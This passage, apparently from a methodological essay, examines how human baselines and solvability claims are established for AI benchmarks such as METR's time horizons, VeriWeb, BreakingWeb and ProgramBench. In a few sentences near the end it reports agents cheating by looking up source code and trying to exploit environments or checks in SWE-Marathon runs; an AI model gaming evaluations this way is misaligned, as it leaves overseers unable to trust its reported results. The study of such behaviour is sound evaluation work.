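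Replying to the contributor's post, one of the paper's authors wrote that METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselines and would have liked them for every task. Another said that METR was more confident that the horizons were growing exponentially than it was about any particular model's horizon.

### Reading the same attempts as a human success rate

Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes out of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench in one part of the paper, and out of about 460 attempts at HCAST in another. Participants therefore succeeded 51% or about 62% of the time, depending on which total is used. Treating either rate as a human score to compare with the models' could be misleading.

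METR tried a version of this by fitting the same curve to people's successes and failures. It paid participants for up to eight hours, so it expected a human time horizon of about eight hours, but the result was about 90 minutes. In the same paper, OpenAI's o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes. Taken literally, these figures would mean that o3 had already overtaken the professionals who set the task lengths.

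Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low, because they wanted to collect successful attempts rather than measure how often people succeed. A participant who gives up after ten minutes to pursue an easier bonus counts as a failure, just like one who works for eight hours without finding the answer.

In the invented example, two of the four engineers finished, so their success rate appears to be 50%, even though all four could have finished within eight hours. Suppose a model passes the task in five of eight attempts, or 63%. It appears more reliable than the engineers, but only because two of them had a reason to stop. Without those two engineers' finishing times, the model also looks too weak on METR's scale, because it gets credit for passing a two-hour task when the task really takes engineers four hours.

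Paying participants to persist would give a more meaningful human success rate, but each failed attempt would then cost up to eight hours of pay. METR also recorded participants' screens and audio, so it could sort the existing failures by whether the person gave up early, lacked the right expertise, or worked to the end and got the wrong answer. Only the last group is clear evidence of how hard the task is for qualified people.

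### How much the noise changes a model's horizon

A year after the original paper, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested how much the results depend on choices in the analysis. METR had just fixed a curve-fitting error, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

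METR measured the noise in its task lengths by comparing different people's successful times on the same task. It found that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of the task's "true" length. It also checked researchers' estimates against successful times, and for those the factor was four.

These figures describe random scatter among people who succeeded. They cannot reveal an error that affects all the successful times, because METR calculates the true length from those same times. The check on estimates also covers only tasks that someone completed under baseline conditions. Estimates could well be worse for the tasks nobody completed, which are the ones METR most needs estimates for.

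Random errors in task lengths cause a problem at the top of the scale, even though some lengths are too high and others too low. Suppose a group of tasks all truly take four hours, but noise spreads their recorded lengths from under two hours to twelve. A model that can do four-hour tasks will then pass some that METR has listed as twelve-hour tasks, and its horizon will look longer than it is. The set has no tasks over 30 hours, so there is little data beyond that point to correct the curve.

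METR tried two ways to estimate this effect. The first was to cap task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. The second was SIMEX, a technique that adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how much the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this gave a horizon of about 7.6 hours, 36% lower than the original estimate.

The second result is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as it believed the data already contained, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon rose by anywhere from zero to 150%. METR couldn't rule out that the best models' horizons should be reduced by anywhere from zero to 60%. The noise made little difference for models before Opus 4.5.

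Neither method accounts for the people who failed. METR lists including them as a reasonable change that it could not make in that analysis. Including them would probably lengthen the estimated task times and raise the horizons, while removing the noise would probably lower the horizons. Nobody has calculated the combined effect.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, when METR left out the publicly available tasks, mostly because the model did very well on RE-Bench, which has only five tasks in the current set. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and took the result as an example of how strongly a few tasks can affect a horizon. The ordinary confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, and they allow for the choice of tasks but not for errors in task lengths.

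The problem gets worse as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

Even a perfectly accurate human time would be an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. The relationship is strong on average. In the original paper, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average model success rates. But how well human time predicts difficulty for a model depends heavily on who was timed.

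On four real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, its contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained the code. One job, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The maintainers already knew the code, while the contractors had to learn it and sometimes the tools too.

The three models METR tried on these issues did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. They failed all 30 attempts at the commenting job, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but less so for one that takes an hour and a half. With so few issues, this evidence is only suggestive, but it supports METR's advice to interpret a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer, not for someone who knows the project.

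The time a person takes on a task can also include periods when they are doing nothing difficult. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from recordings that programmers had shared of their command-line work. An automated process turned each recording into a task with a reference solution and hidden checks. The recordings also show how long each person took, so the researchers could compare human time with the success of eight models on 200 reviewed tasks.

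A task can take a person a long time because it requires many commands or because one command starts a slow program. In the second case, a model only has to enter the right command and wait. The number of commands in the reference solution therefore separated easy tasks from hard ones better than the person's time did.

| Commands in the reference solution | Length of the human recording | Average success rate of the eight models |
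|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Over 180 seconds | 51.0% |
| 21 or more | Under 60 seconds | 25.0% |
| 21 or more | Any of the time groups | 25.0% to 41.2% |

The number of commands isn't a perfect measure either. Success rates reached 70.6% in some groups of tasks with 6–10 commands, compared with 51.0% for slow tasks with 1–5 commands. Dividing 200 tasks by both time and number of commands leaves few tasks in each group, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

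The finding applies only partly to METR's times. Most of the people in the recordings were giving planned demonstrations, whereas METR's participants saw their tasks for the first time and had to work out what to do. A demonstration by someone who already knows the answer can be very short even if finding the answer took days. Such a demonstration shows that the original work was possible, but the demonstrator never saw the instructions that Chu and colleagues later generated from it.

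METR's times also include activities that have little to do with difficulty. Its staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or learning how to submit an answer. On very short tasks, a few minutes' difference between two tasks may reflect only the length of their instructions. Waiting time is easier to exclude. METR's quality-assurance testers stop the clock while long programs run, so their times should mostly avoid the problem that Chu and colleagues found.

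### How precise one or two times can be

METR's estimate of the variation between people is more realistic than the spread assumed for the invented engineer. METR puts the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the time at 0.78 for a single successful time and 1.05 for a researcher's estimate. If the errors are random, the recorded length of a task has the following accuracy.

| Basis for the task's length | 80% chance of being within a factor of | 95% chance of being within a factor of |
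|---|---|---|
| Researcher's estimate | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| One successful time | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Two successful times | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Four successful times | 1.6 | 2.1 |

If one person takes an hour, the task's true length is probably between 13 minutes and 4.6 hours. If a second person also takes an hour, the likely range narrows to between 20 minutes and three hours. One or two completion times therefore give the task's order of magnitude, which is enough to distinguish a ten-minute task from a ten-hour one, but not a one-hour task from a two-hour one.

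Averaging across tasks gives a more accurate length because random errors partly cancel. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical online post, points out that METR's original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that the leading models reached in 2025. If each task had only one successful human time, the average length of the 14 would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. With 100 such tasks, the factor would be below 1.2. But more accurate lengths don't make 14 tasks a representative sample of software work.

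Averaging over more tasks does not remove an error that runs in the same direction on all of them. If giving up early halves the recorded length of every task, the average will also be half what it should be. This would have little effect on METR's estimate of the rate of progress, because doubling every task length to correct the error would double every horizon and leave the growth rate unchanged. METR found in its original paper that horizons doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. The correction would therefore shift the date at which models reached any given horizon by one doubling, or about seven months.

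An error that changes with task length is more serious because it also distorts the growth rate. METR found one when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, whose reviewers had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer familiar with the code. METR timed its own contractors on four tasks that the reviewers had estimated at under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two tasks estimated at one to four hours, the contractors took between two and three hours. The estimates were therefore much too low for easy tasks and about right for longer ones.

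This makes progress look faster, because it lowers the horizons of weak models, which pass mostly easy tasks, more than those of strong models. Horizons doubled about every 70 days with the SWE-bench estimates, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the reviewers' estimates may explain the difference. The bias in METR's own measured times probably makes progress look slower, because people gave up most often on long tasks, so those tasks would look too short.

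## How time limits, practice and marking rules change the result

METR's task lengths depend partly on when participants chose to stop. In three other studies, whether tasks looked solvable depended even more on the time limit, whether people could practise, and how strictly the researchers marked the answers.

### Two hours or twelve minutes

*VeriWeb* has 302 research questions that require combining facts from several websites. One asks for the earliest known warship that sank on its maiden voyage, along with details such as its location and the museum that displays it. *VeriWeb* puts human performance very close to 100% because people produced all the reference answers. Thirty annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree, worked on these answers in sessions of one to two hours without AI tools.

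The five other people who completed no questions had 12 minutes for each one, about as long as the deep-research and browser agents usually took. The only human scores are for partial answers. The builders drew ten questions at random from each of five difficulty levels.

| Level | How AI agents had done on these questions | Share of answer items people got right in 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least one agent solved the question | 47% |
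| 2 | None solved it, but agents averaged over 15% of the items | 40% |
| 3 | None solved it; average of 5–15% | 15% |
| 4 | None solved it; average below 5% | 6% |
| 5 | No agent got anything right | 1% |

Human performance on the same benchmark could be reported as nearly 100% or as zero. Time probably explains much of the difference, since 12 minutes is a tenth to a fifth of an annotator's session. People who find almost half of the items in 12 minutes could plausibly find the rest in an hour or two. The questions may take less time than the sessions suggest, because annotators had to record their screens, highlight each finding with the mouse and work without the browser's find function.

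The 1% score on level 5 doesn't show whether more time would help. People would score almost nothing in 12 minutes whether the questions needed several hours of work or had wrong reference answers.

The levels also make it hard to compare people with agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, got 93% of the items on level 1 as a deep-research agent, about twice the human score. But level 1 contains only questions that some agent had already solved, which gives agents an advantage. The decline in human scores from level 1 to level 5 is more informative, because the builders set the levels without using human results. It suggests that the questions agents find hard are also hard for people short of time, or that some of them are faulty.

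### Producing a reference answer is not solving the task unseen

The annotators had advantages over the agents. They had a breakdown of each question into about four sub-questions, while the prompt for the deep-research agents contained only the question. They could reword or merge sub-questions, and reviewers could adjust the wording to fit the data the annotators found. Two review teams checked each answer and sent it back for correction if necessary. A newcomer would have to answer a fixed question without this feedback.

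The 100% figure is also circular. The annotators' answers define what counts as correct, so the annotators would score 100% even if some of those answers were wrong.

The warship question shows that the reviews did not catch every error. Its answer is the *Vasa*, a Swedish ship that sank in 1628. The question asks for the sea area and the country's exclusive economic zone, but the reference answer gives the location as "Stockholm, Sweden". The answers to the sub-questions contain clearer mistakes. They list the Vasa Museum as the ship's discoverer, although the museum opened decades after the ship's recovery in 1961, and they give 1906 instead of 1915 as the year the *Lusitania* sank. Neither mistake affects the final answer. If similar mistakes reached the final answers to other questions, a careful newcomer's correct answers would be marked wrong.

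The annotators' work is still useful evidence, much like a reference solution in software, because it shows that a person found an answer on the public web that satisfied several reviewers. To show that the questions can be solved as posed, the builders would need to give them to new people with enough time. If two newcomers each spent up to two hours on each of the ten sampled level 5 questions, the test would take at most 40 person-hours.

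### First attempts and practised attempts

People can also do better because they have tried the task before. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 browser tasks on seven self-hosted websites modelled on services such as Gmail and Amazon. Each task has a normal version and one with a deliberate fault that a competent user should be able to work around. For example, the site may show a message that a change was saved when it wasn't, so the user has to check and try again. A program then checks from the site's stored data whether the user made every required change without altering anything protected.

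Four people took part in the main human study, which covered both versions of 140 tasks. Different people did the two versions of each task, so nobody could use experience of the normal site on the faulty one. Each participant first attempted a task with only the instructions, which Yin and colleagues call a "cold" attempt. The researchers' software then reset the site, and the participant immediately made a "warm" attempt at the same task, whether or not the first had succeeded.

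| Version | Attempt | Tasks passed | Median time | Median browser events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 107 of 140 (76.4%) | 75.7 seconds | 37 |
| Normal | Repeat | 113 of 140 (80.7%) | 32.3 seconds | 26.5 |
| Faulty | First | 93 of 140 (66.4%) | 82.0 seconds | 47 |
| Faulty | Repeat | 105 of 140 (75.0%) | 39.7 seconds | 32 |

Browser events are actions such as clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. On the repeat, people needed about half the time and roughly 30% fewer events.

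Yin and colleagues estimate solvability from first attempts and use repeat attempts as a reference for efficiency. This makes sense because after one attempt, a participant knows where the buttons are and may know which message not to trust, so passing on a repeat attempt could depend on knowledge that the instructions don't contain.

When measuring efficiency, it helps to exclude the time people spend getting to know the site, because an agent that explored aimlessly could otherwise look efficient next to a person doing the same. People's repeat attempts are closer to the work the task requires, although Yin and colleagues do not claim that people found the shortest route.

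The comparison with AI also depends on whether people's first or repeat attempts are used. The best of the six main agents in the study used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, and passed 72.1% of the normal tasks and 44.5% of the faulty ones. Yin and colleagues compare it with people's repeat attempts, which puts people ahead by 8.6 and 30.5 percentage points. But the agents start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so first attempts are a fairer comparison. On first attempts, people lead by 4.3 and 21.9 points.

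The 4.3-point lead is too small to mean much, since sampling error alone makes the human pass rate uncertain by about seven points in either direction. The agent's percentages also match its results on all 519 tasks, so people and the agent may not have attempted the same mix of tasks.

Practice also changes how much the faults appear to slow people down. The faults added about six seconds to the median time on first attempts and about seven on repeats. These were increases of 8% and 23%, and the percentage is larger on repeats mainly because the normal task takes much less time.

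### Slips or broken tasks

People failed 33 of the 140 normal tasks on their first attempt, but those 33 tasks aren't necessarily all broken. One participant passed 31 of 35 normal tasks at first and 30 on the repeat, so they failed at least one task that they had passed the first time.

The four participants' pass rates on normal tasks ranged from 60% to 89% on first attempts and from 74% to 86% on repeats. They worked on different tasks, which may explain some of the spread, but the narrower range on repeats suggests that unfamiliarity with the sites also mattered.

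Four more people attempted 35 of the task versions and got the same result as the original participant, pass or fail, in 24 of them. If everyone passes 78% of the time and the results are otherwise unrelated, two people will agree in 66% of cases (0.78² + 0.22²), or about 23 of 35. Broken tasks would raise the agreement because both people would fail them. The observed agreement is very close to what unrelated results would produce, so most of the failures were probably individual slips. With only 35 pairs, though, a few broken tasks could easily go unnoticed.

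The study also doesn't prove that people can solve every task. People failed 35 of the faulty versions on the repeat, and some of these may have no human pass at all.

All eight participants were research collaborators, so they came to their first attempts less fresh than the ARC-AGI-3 players, who were members of the public trying unreleased games. Yin and colleagues didn't assign any of the four main participants a website that participant had designed, but acknowledge that annotators may have used the real services before. The collaborators presumably also knew that the project involved planted faults, which could make them quicker than an ordinary user to doubt a "Saved" message. If so, the faults would affect the public more than the 10-point drop on first attempts suggests.

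### Strict and loose marking of the same answers

In the previous two studies, people repeated the work under new conditions. Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka (2026) instead marked one set of human answers twice in *Image-Space Rule Discovery*. Their benchmark is visual rather than agentic. An image-editing model receives a picture of a worksheet and must draw the answer on it in red without changing anything else. The 11 task types include marking the midpoint of a line, copying a circled letter and circling every dot.

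To check that people can solve the worksheets, four unpaid volunteers, including one author, each answered the same 110 items by clicking or typing. Of their 440 responses, 423 (96.1%) passed strict marking and 439 (99.8%) passed loose marking.

Sixteen of the 17 strict failures came from the worksheets that ask for a circle around every dot. Of the 40 responses to these worksheets, 24 (60%) passed strict marking and all 40 passed loose marking. The same answers were marked both ways, so differences in ability or effort cannot explain the gap.

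Results on the other tasks also suggest that the participants were capable of this one. They counted dots without mistakes, so they could see them. They also marked the midpoints of lines and the centres of shapes perfectly under the strict rule, which suggests that they could click accurately.

The rules for marking the models' drawings suggest what may have gone wrong. The strict rule requires each circle to be centred within 22 pixels of the correct position and allows no extra marks, while the loose rule allows 36 pixels and one extra mark. If people's clicks were marked by something like the strict rule, one click 25 pixels off or one accidental extra click would fail the whole worksheet, even if it was obvious which dots the person meant.

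By contrast, one participant's response to a task about marking where lines cross failed under both rules. The other three participants passed the same item, so it is solvable and the failure was probably that person's mistake.

The marking rule could decide which worksheets a builder keeps. Under loose marking, all ten dot-circling worksheets have four successful solvers. Under strict marking, there are 16 failures, so up to four worksheets could have no successful solvers. A builder who required two solvers per item, as ARC Prize does, might then reject worksheets that have nothing wrong with them.

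A looser rule can also accept bad work. Sugiyama and colleagues had three people judge a separate set of 440 model outputs by strict and loose standards, then compared the majority verdicts with the automatic marking. The raters rejected 31% of the outputs that passed the automatic loose rule and 10% of those that passed the strict rule. But the strict rule failed 17% of the outputs that the raters accepted. It is therefore better to check disputed answers, such as the 16 on the dot worksheets, than to simply choose the more generous rule.

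### When one participant is an author

Sugiyama and colleagues released only pooled results, so readers can't exclude the answers of the author, who may have had inside knowledge. But even if the author passed every item under strict marking, the other three would still have passed 313 of 330, or 94.8%.

The author could have made a larger difference on the dot-circling worksheets, where the other three participants' strict pass rate is between 47% and 80%, depending on how the author did.

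The solvability result holds without the author's responses, however. Only one of the 440 responses failed under loose marking, so at least two of the three other volunteers passed every item.

### Which conditions a solvability claim must state

A claim that people can solve a task should include the time allowed, any prior exposure to the task, the tools, the interface and the marking rule, because readers need these details to judge where else the result applies. If someone can solve a task under hard conditions, it is also solvable under easier ones, but success under easy conditions does not show that the task is solvable under harder ones.

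| Condition | A pass under this condition | also shows solvability under this one |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 12 minutes | Two hours |
| Prior exposure | First attempt | Attempt after practice |
| Tools | No AI assistance | Optional AI assistance |
| Marking rule | Strict | Loose |

A failure under lenient conditions implies a failure under stricter ones, but not the reverse. Someone who can't finish in two hours wouldn't have finished the same attempt in 12 minutes, but the five people who ran out of time on *VeriWeb* might have succeeded with two hours. A benchmark builder can therefore save money by testing people under strict conditions first and relaxing the conditions only for tasks nobody passes.

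The table leaves out the interface because interfaces often can't be clearly ranked from hard to easy. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that their volunteers' results are not a human baseline for image editing, since clicking on a dot is different from drawing a circle around it without disturbing the rest of the picture. Their success shows that people can work out the answers, but not that anyone could produce a drawing that passes the models' checks.

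People and models can also get different instructions. In a quarter of the main model tests, the only instruction was "Edit the image", which leaves out the actual task, such as putting a red dot at the midpoint of a line. Nano Banana Pro, the best model, passed 11.3% of those tests and 61.2% of the others, for an overall score of 48.7%. The volunteers scored almost perfectly, so they must have known what to do, and their results don't show whether people can solve the worksheets without proper instructions.

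Yin and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 passed about 61% of the normal browser tasks when its software supplied the page as text, but only 10% when it received only screenshots. People also work from the displayed page, so when they pass a task, they show that the page contains enough information to complete it. A builder who gives agents a text version has to check separately that the text includes everything the task requires.

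## ProgramBench: a dispute about solvability without a human baseline

ProgramBench, a programming benchmark from May 2026, has no human results, unlike the browser tasks, web searches and worksheets. Its creators argue that every task is solvable because a program that passes each task's tests already exists, but critics suspect that some tasks are impossible.

In each of the 200 tasks in *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the solver has to write a new program, in any language, that behaves the same way as an existing open-source program. The existing programs range from cmatrix, a small terminal animation, to FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The solver gets the program's documentation and compiled executable, and can run the executable with any input, but can't read the code inside it or use the internet.

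The hidden tests run the new program on various inputs and check effects such as the text it prints and the files it creates. Half of the tasks have at least 770 tests, and a solver must pass every one of a task's tests to resolve it. At release, none of nine AI models had resolved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

Requiring a program to pass every test is very strict. If a program had a 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, independently of the others, it would pass them all about once in 2,300 tries. At 99.9% per test, it would still fail at least one test more than half the time. Real tests aren't independent, because one bug often breaks several, but a program that works for almost every purpose can still easily count as a failure.

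Yang and colleagues did not run a formal human study. They guess that an average task could take a person or team days, weeks or even months. Even at one working week per task, one person would need about four years to attempt all 200. Nobody appears to have published a human attempt since. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reused 14 of the tasks to study how AI agents manage their working time, but did not test any people.

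### What the original program proves

Yang and colleagues call the tasks "solvable by construction". An AI agent writes the tests, and the builders run each one on the original program several times, keeping only those the program passes every time. Each test checks something visible from outside the program. The solver has the same executable, so can run the same command and see the expected result.

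This shows that a single program can pass all the checks, so they don't contradict each other as they do in the invented customer-list task. Yang and colleagues add that any general-purpose programming language can in principle reproduce the behaviour, so a solver can succeed without using the original program's language.

But the original programmers never did the task that ProgramBench sets. They could choose any sensible behaviour for a case such as an empty file, but the solver has to find out what they chose and match it. Even a bug in the original counts as correct behaviour if a test covers it. The original programmers also had far more time. The median project is 7.9 years old and has had 22 contributors.

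Being able to run the executable helps a great deal, but solvers only learn how it behaves on the inputs they think to try. Yang and colleagues accept this and consider thorough exploration part of what the benchmark measures. That seems fair when the documentation mentions an option and the solver has to try unusual values for it, but it is harder to defend when nothing would lead a sensible person to the behaviour. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critical online post, gives the extreme example of a program that behaves normally until it receives one particular string, which a solver could type but would have no reason to try.

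The original program's ability to pass every test also doesn't rule out faults in the materials given to the solver. An AI agent prepared the documentation by removing source code and details of how the program works. If it had also deleted the only page describing an option, the original program would still pass every test. A person working from the remaining documents might notice the gap or fail because of it.

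### The disputed seqtk subcommands

Yang and colleagues agree that undocumented functions could make a task close to impossible. They report that they reviewed all 200 projects and found none where a supported behaviour was entirely missing from the solver's materials. Their audit also found no tests that used a flag or subcommand missing from the documentation. (A subcommand is a word typed after a program's name to select one of its functions.)

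The critical post disputes this for seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences that ProgramBench rates as easy. According to the post, the hidden tests use two subcommands that the solver's documentation does not mention: `hrum`, which finds runs of a repeated letter, and `kfreq`, which counts short sequences. The post also says the agent that wrote the tests knew these subcommands were undocumented.

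These claims can't both be right. If the post is correct, the audit missed at least one task. That would not be very surprising, because ProgramBench has 248,853 tests, and reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 690 hours. Checking seqtk alone should take minutes. Anyone with the task's files could search the documentation and help text for the two names, then look for them in the tests. The authors do not appear to have published such a check or a correction.

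The post's claim is plausible because of how the agent wrote the tests. The agent could read the source code and was told to increase *line coverage*, the share of the program's lines that run during testing. Lines in an undocumented function count toward coverage only if a test runs them, so the agent had a reason to test such functions. In the projects Yang and colleagues measured, the generated tests covered 79.7% of lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. High coverage makes it harder for a poor copy to pass, but it also makes tests of obscure functions more likely.

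A solver might still find the subcommands by trying all of the roughly 12 million possible five-letter names, which would take a computer 3.3 hours at 1,000 per second. This would work only if the solver suspected that hidden subcommands existed and the program responded differently to real and invented names. Yang and colleagues write that a benchmark shouldn't encourage this kind of blind probing. So the seqtk task might be technically solvable but unfair, because most competent developers would leave the two functions out.

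The complaint about discarded tests is weaker, because a discarded test doesn't count and so can't make a task impossible. A commenter on the post, who says they are not a professional software engineer, found that one task had 79 tests, about 10% of its total, marked as ignored because the original program failed them. The commenter took this as a sign that the tests don't measure correctness. But Yang and colleagues describe the same filtering in their paper, and the remaining tests match the original program, whose behavior the benchmark defines as correct.

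The discarded tests show that the agent often wrote tests that didn't work, but the risk to solvability comes from unreliable tests that the filter missed. Suppose the original program passes a test 90% of the time because the result depends on timing. If the builders ran the test three times, it would have a 73% chance of surviving the filter, and a perfect copy of the program would then fail one marking in ten.

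Another possible fault is a test that depends on how the original program calculates, such as one that checks the last digit of a long decimal. Yang and colleagues identified five programs where this could plausibly happen, including a calculator and a molecular simulator, but found no such tests on manual inspection. The builders of MirrorCode, a similar benchmark, dealt with the problem by selecting programs that seemed feasible for a human engineer to rebuild. Yang and colleagues rejected that approach because they found deciding which behaviours matter too subjective, and too slow for 200 programs.

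Even if the post is right about seqtk, undocumented subcommands are unlikely to explain most of the models' failures. Half of all runs passed no more than 32% of their tests. Opus 4.7 passed an average of 73.8% on easy tasks and 25.0% on hard ones, so it failed many tests that nobody has disputed. The seqtk claim matters most for the headline result of zero tasks resolved, because a single unfair test makes a task impossible to resolve. A task can still meet the 95% measure if unfair tests make up less than 5% of its total.

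John Yang, the benchmark's lead author, responded to the general criticism in Snorkel AI's interview *Benchtalks #2* (2026) by recalling that people also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. That is a good reason not to read too much into early scores of zero. But SWE-bench's history also supports the critics, because OpenAI found dozens of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified even though models eventually solved most of it.

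Yang also said in the interview that FFmpeg's source code exists, but this repeats the original argument and doesn't resolve the dispute about seqtk. He placed ProgramBench on the fourth of five difficulty levels, the last two of which cover things that "humans can't do", but then explained that people could do this work if they had much longer than a model needs. This fits the paper's claim that the tasks are solvable only without a time limit. The models had six hours per task and submitted their work early in 98% of runs, so time rarely stopped them. A person given six hours would almost certainly run out of time on most tasks.

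### Unfair tasks with real human fixes

SWE-bench Pro shows why a reference solution isn't enough. Each of its tasks has a human-written fix that passes the tests, yet in July 2026 OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks (roughly 220) to be broken.

OpenAI's audit checked whether the solver could have known what the tests required. AI agents examined suspicious tasks by running the tests and studying how models had failed. They tried to separate ordinary ambiguity, which a solver can often settle by reading nearby code, from missing requirements. A researcher then made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each suspicious task, using the task description, the tests and the human fix.

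This kind of review takes much less work than solving a task, and it can find a hidden requirement that one lucky solver might meet without noticing. Reviewers can confirm that the description never mentions a function name, but because they have seen the answer, they have to guess whether someone new to the task would have worked it out. They might think a requirement is more obvious than it is, or miss a route that a patient solver would find.

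The 30% figure doesn't apply to ProgramBench. Many unfair software tests, like the one that required a function called `get_annotation`, depend on names inside the code. ProgramBench's tests only run the finished program, so they can't require a particular function name. Its solvers can also check expected behaviour by running the original program, which SWE-bench Pro's solvers can't do. The audit does show that hundreds of tasks can have genuine, working fixes and still be unfair to someone who hasn't seen those fixes.

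### GPT-5.5's success on cmatrix

An AI model first resolved a ProgramBench task about a week after the benchmark's release. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's authors, announced on 12 May that GPT-5.5 had solved cmatrix, which Yang describes as one of the easiest tasks. The model solved it at two settings, "high" and "xhigh", writing one program in C and the other in Python. The next day, Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest* listed the xhigh version as having resolved one of the 200 tasks (0.5%) and almost resolved 27 (13.5%).

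According to BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, GPT-5.5's run at the high setting cost $3.17 and took 34 calls to the model. GPT-5.5 first tried more than forty flag combinations to see how the original behaved. It then wrote a complete program and made five small corrections before submitting it.

This is good evidence that cmatrix is solvable, so all nine models failed it at release because it was hard for them, not because it was broken. This result also shows that a solver can pass a full set of tests written by an agent that had read the source code, at least for a small program.

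GPT-5.5's result on cmatrix is weaker evidence about what a person could do, because the model may have known things that weren't in the task. cmatrix is public, so its source code could well have been in the training data. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. A model that remembers an undocumented subcommand can pass a test that a person new to the program would fail.

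Press (2026), another of the benchmark's authors, answers the general worry about public data by noting that models score almost nothing on such benchmarks at first, which he takes as proof that they don't memorise the answers. The low scores suggest that models can't reproduce whole programs from memory well enough to pass, but a model could still have remembered a few details of one small program and worked out the rest. Writing the solution in Python when the original is in another language makes direct copying less likely, but a remembered subcommand is equally useful in any language.

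GPT-5.5 ran dozens of experiments with cmatrix's flags, which suggests that it learned much of the program's behaviour by observation. Someone could test this further by checking the record of the run to see whether each behaviour in the finished program appears in the documentation or in an earlier experiment. Any behaviour that appears in neither would have been guessed or remembered.

An AI can also succeed by cheating. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access in a separate experiment, a panel of nine AI judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the three stronger models' tasks, mostly because the model had looked up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so even a careful check of the records can leave doubt about whether a model cheated. ProgramBench's ordinary runs have no internet access, which makes the GPT-5.5 result more trustworthy.

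One solved task is weak evidence that the other 199 can be solved. In October 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko still wrote that ProgramBench contained many tasks that the best agents can't complete. For those tasks, the evidence of solvability is still the original program and the benchmark authors' audit. Evidence from later AI successes also arrives last for the hardest tasks, where readers most need to know whether a score of zero is due to the models or the benchmark.

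### AI-assisted people and expert time estimates

A person could attempt a task with help from an AI model, as participants in AppSci-Bench did for business tasks. This could take much less time than working unaided, and could be done long before a model could complete the task alone. For ProgramBench, the person could decide which behaviours to investigate and leave most of the programming to the model. A pass would show that the task is solvable, but the model could still supply memorized details of a public program. To prevent this, the builders could include some unpublished programs and have people attempt those.

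Some benchmark builders report expert estimates of how long people would need. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 very long tasks, such as writing a C compiler or building a workplace chat service, estimated at 40 to 400 hours each. One attempt at every task would therefore take between 800 and 8,000 hours, and a single 400-hour task would occupy a full-time engineer for ten weeks.

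These estimates help explain why there is no human baseline, but they are not evidence that the tasks are solvable, because anyone who estimates that a task takes 100 hours has already assumed that it can be done. The 11 people who wrote the tasks also supplied time estimates, and they knew the answers. As with METR's estimates, actual times can confirm these estimates only for tasks that someone has finished.

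SWE-Marathon instead supports solvability with a human-written reference solution for each task, which passes the task's checks. An agent that does nothing has to fail those checks. Before accepting a task, the builders usually ran three trials with leading AI agents and read the logs to see whether failures came from the agent or from ambiguous instructions, missing software or unreliable checks. Most tasks also include some visible tests, because Desai and colleagues thought fully hidden ones might force them to write over-specific instructions.

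Visible tests could have prevented the dispute over seqtk. A solver who had seen even one test that used `kfreq` would have known that the function existed and could have studied it by running the original program. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* similarly suggests telling the solver how many tests failed or describing the failures. A solver could then write a program that stores the expected answers, so the builders would have to keep other tests hidden. The post also suggests testing only behaviour that a solver can reasonably find, and giving more weight to important functions.

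AI agents have since solved some SWE-Marathon tasks, although the best setup succeeded in fewer than 30% of its attempts. Those successes need review, because Desai and colleagues found that agents tried to exploit the environment or the checks in 13.8% of runs. If an agent solves a task without such exploits within its limit of two to ten hours, the task is solvable, but this doesn't confirm that a person would need 40 or 400 hours.

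### What one person on one small task could have settled

ProgramBench's builders could have tested one person at a modest cost. They rate 28 of the 200 tasks as easy, and the smallest program has 212 lines of code. A programmer who had never read the source could have attempted one of the easy tasks with the same documents and executable that the models had, perhaps over several days instead of six hours.

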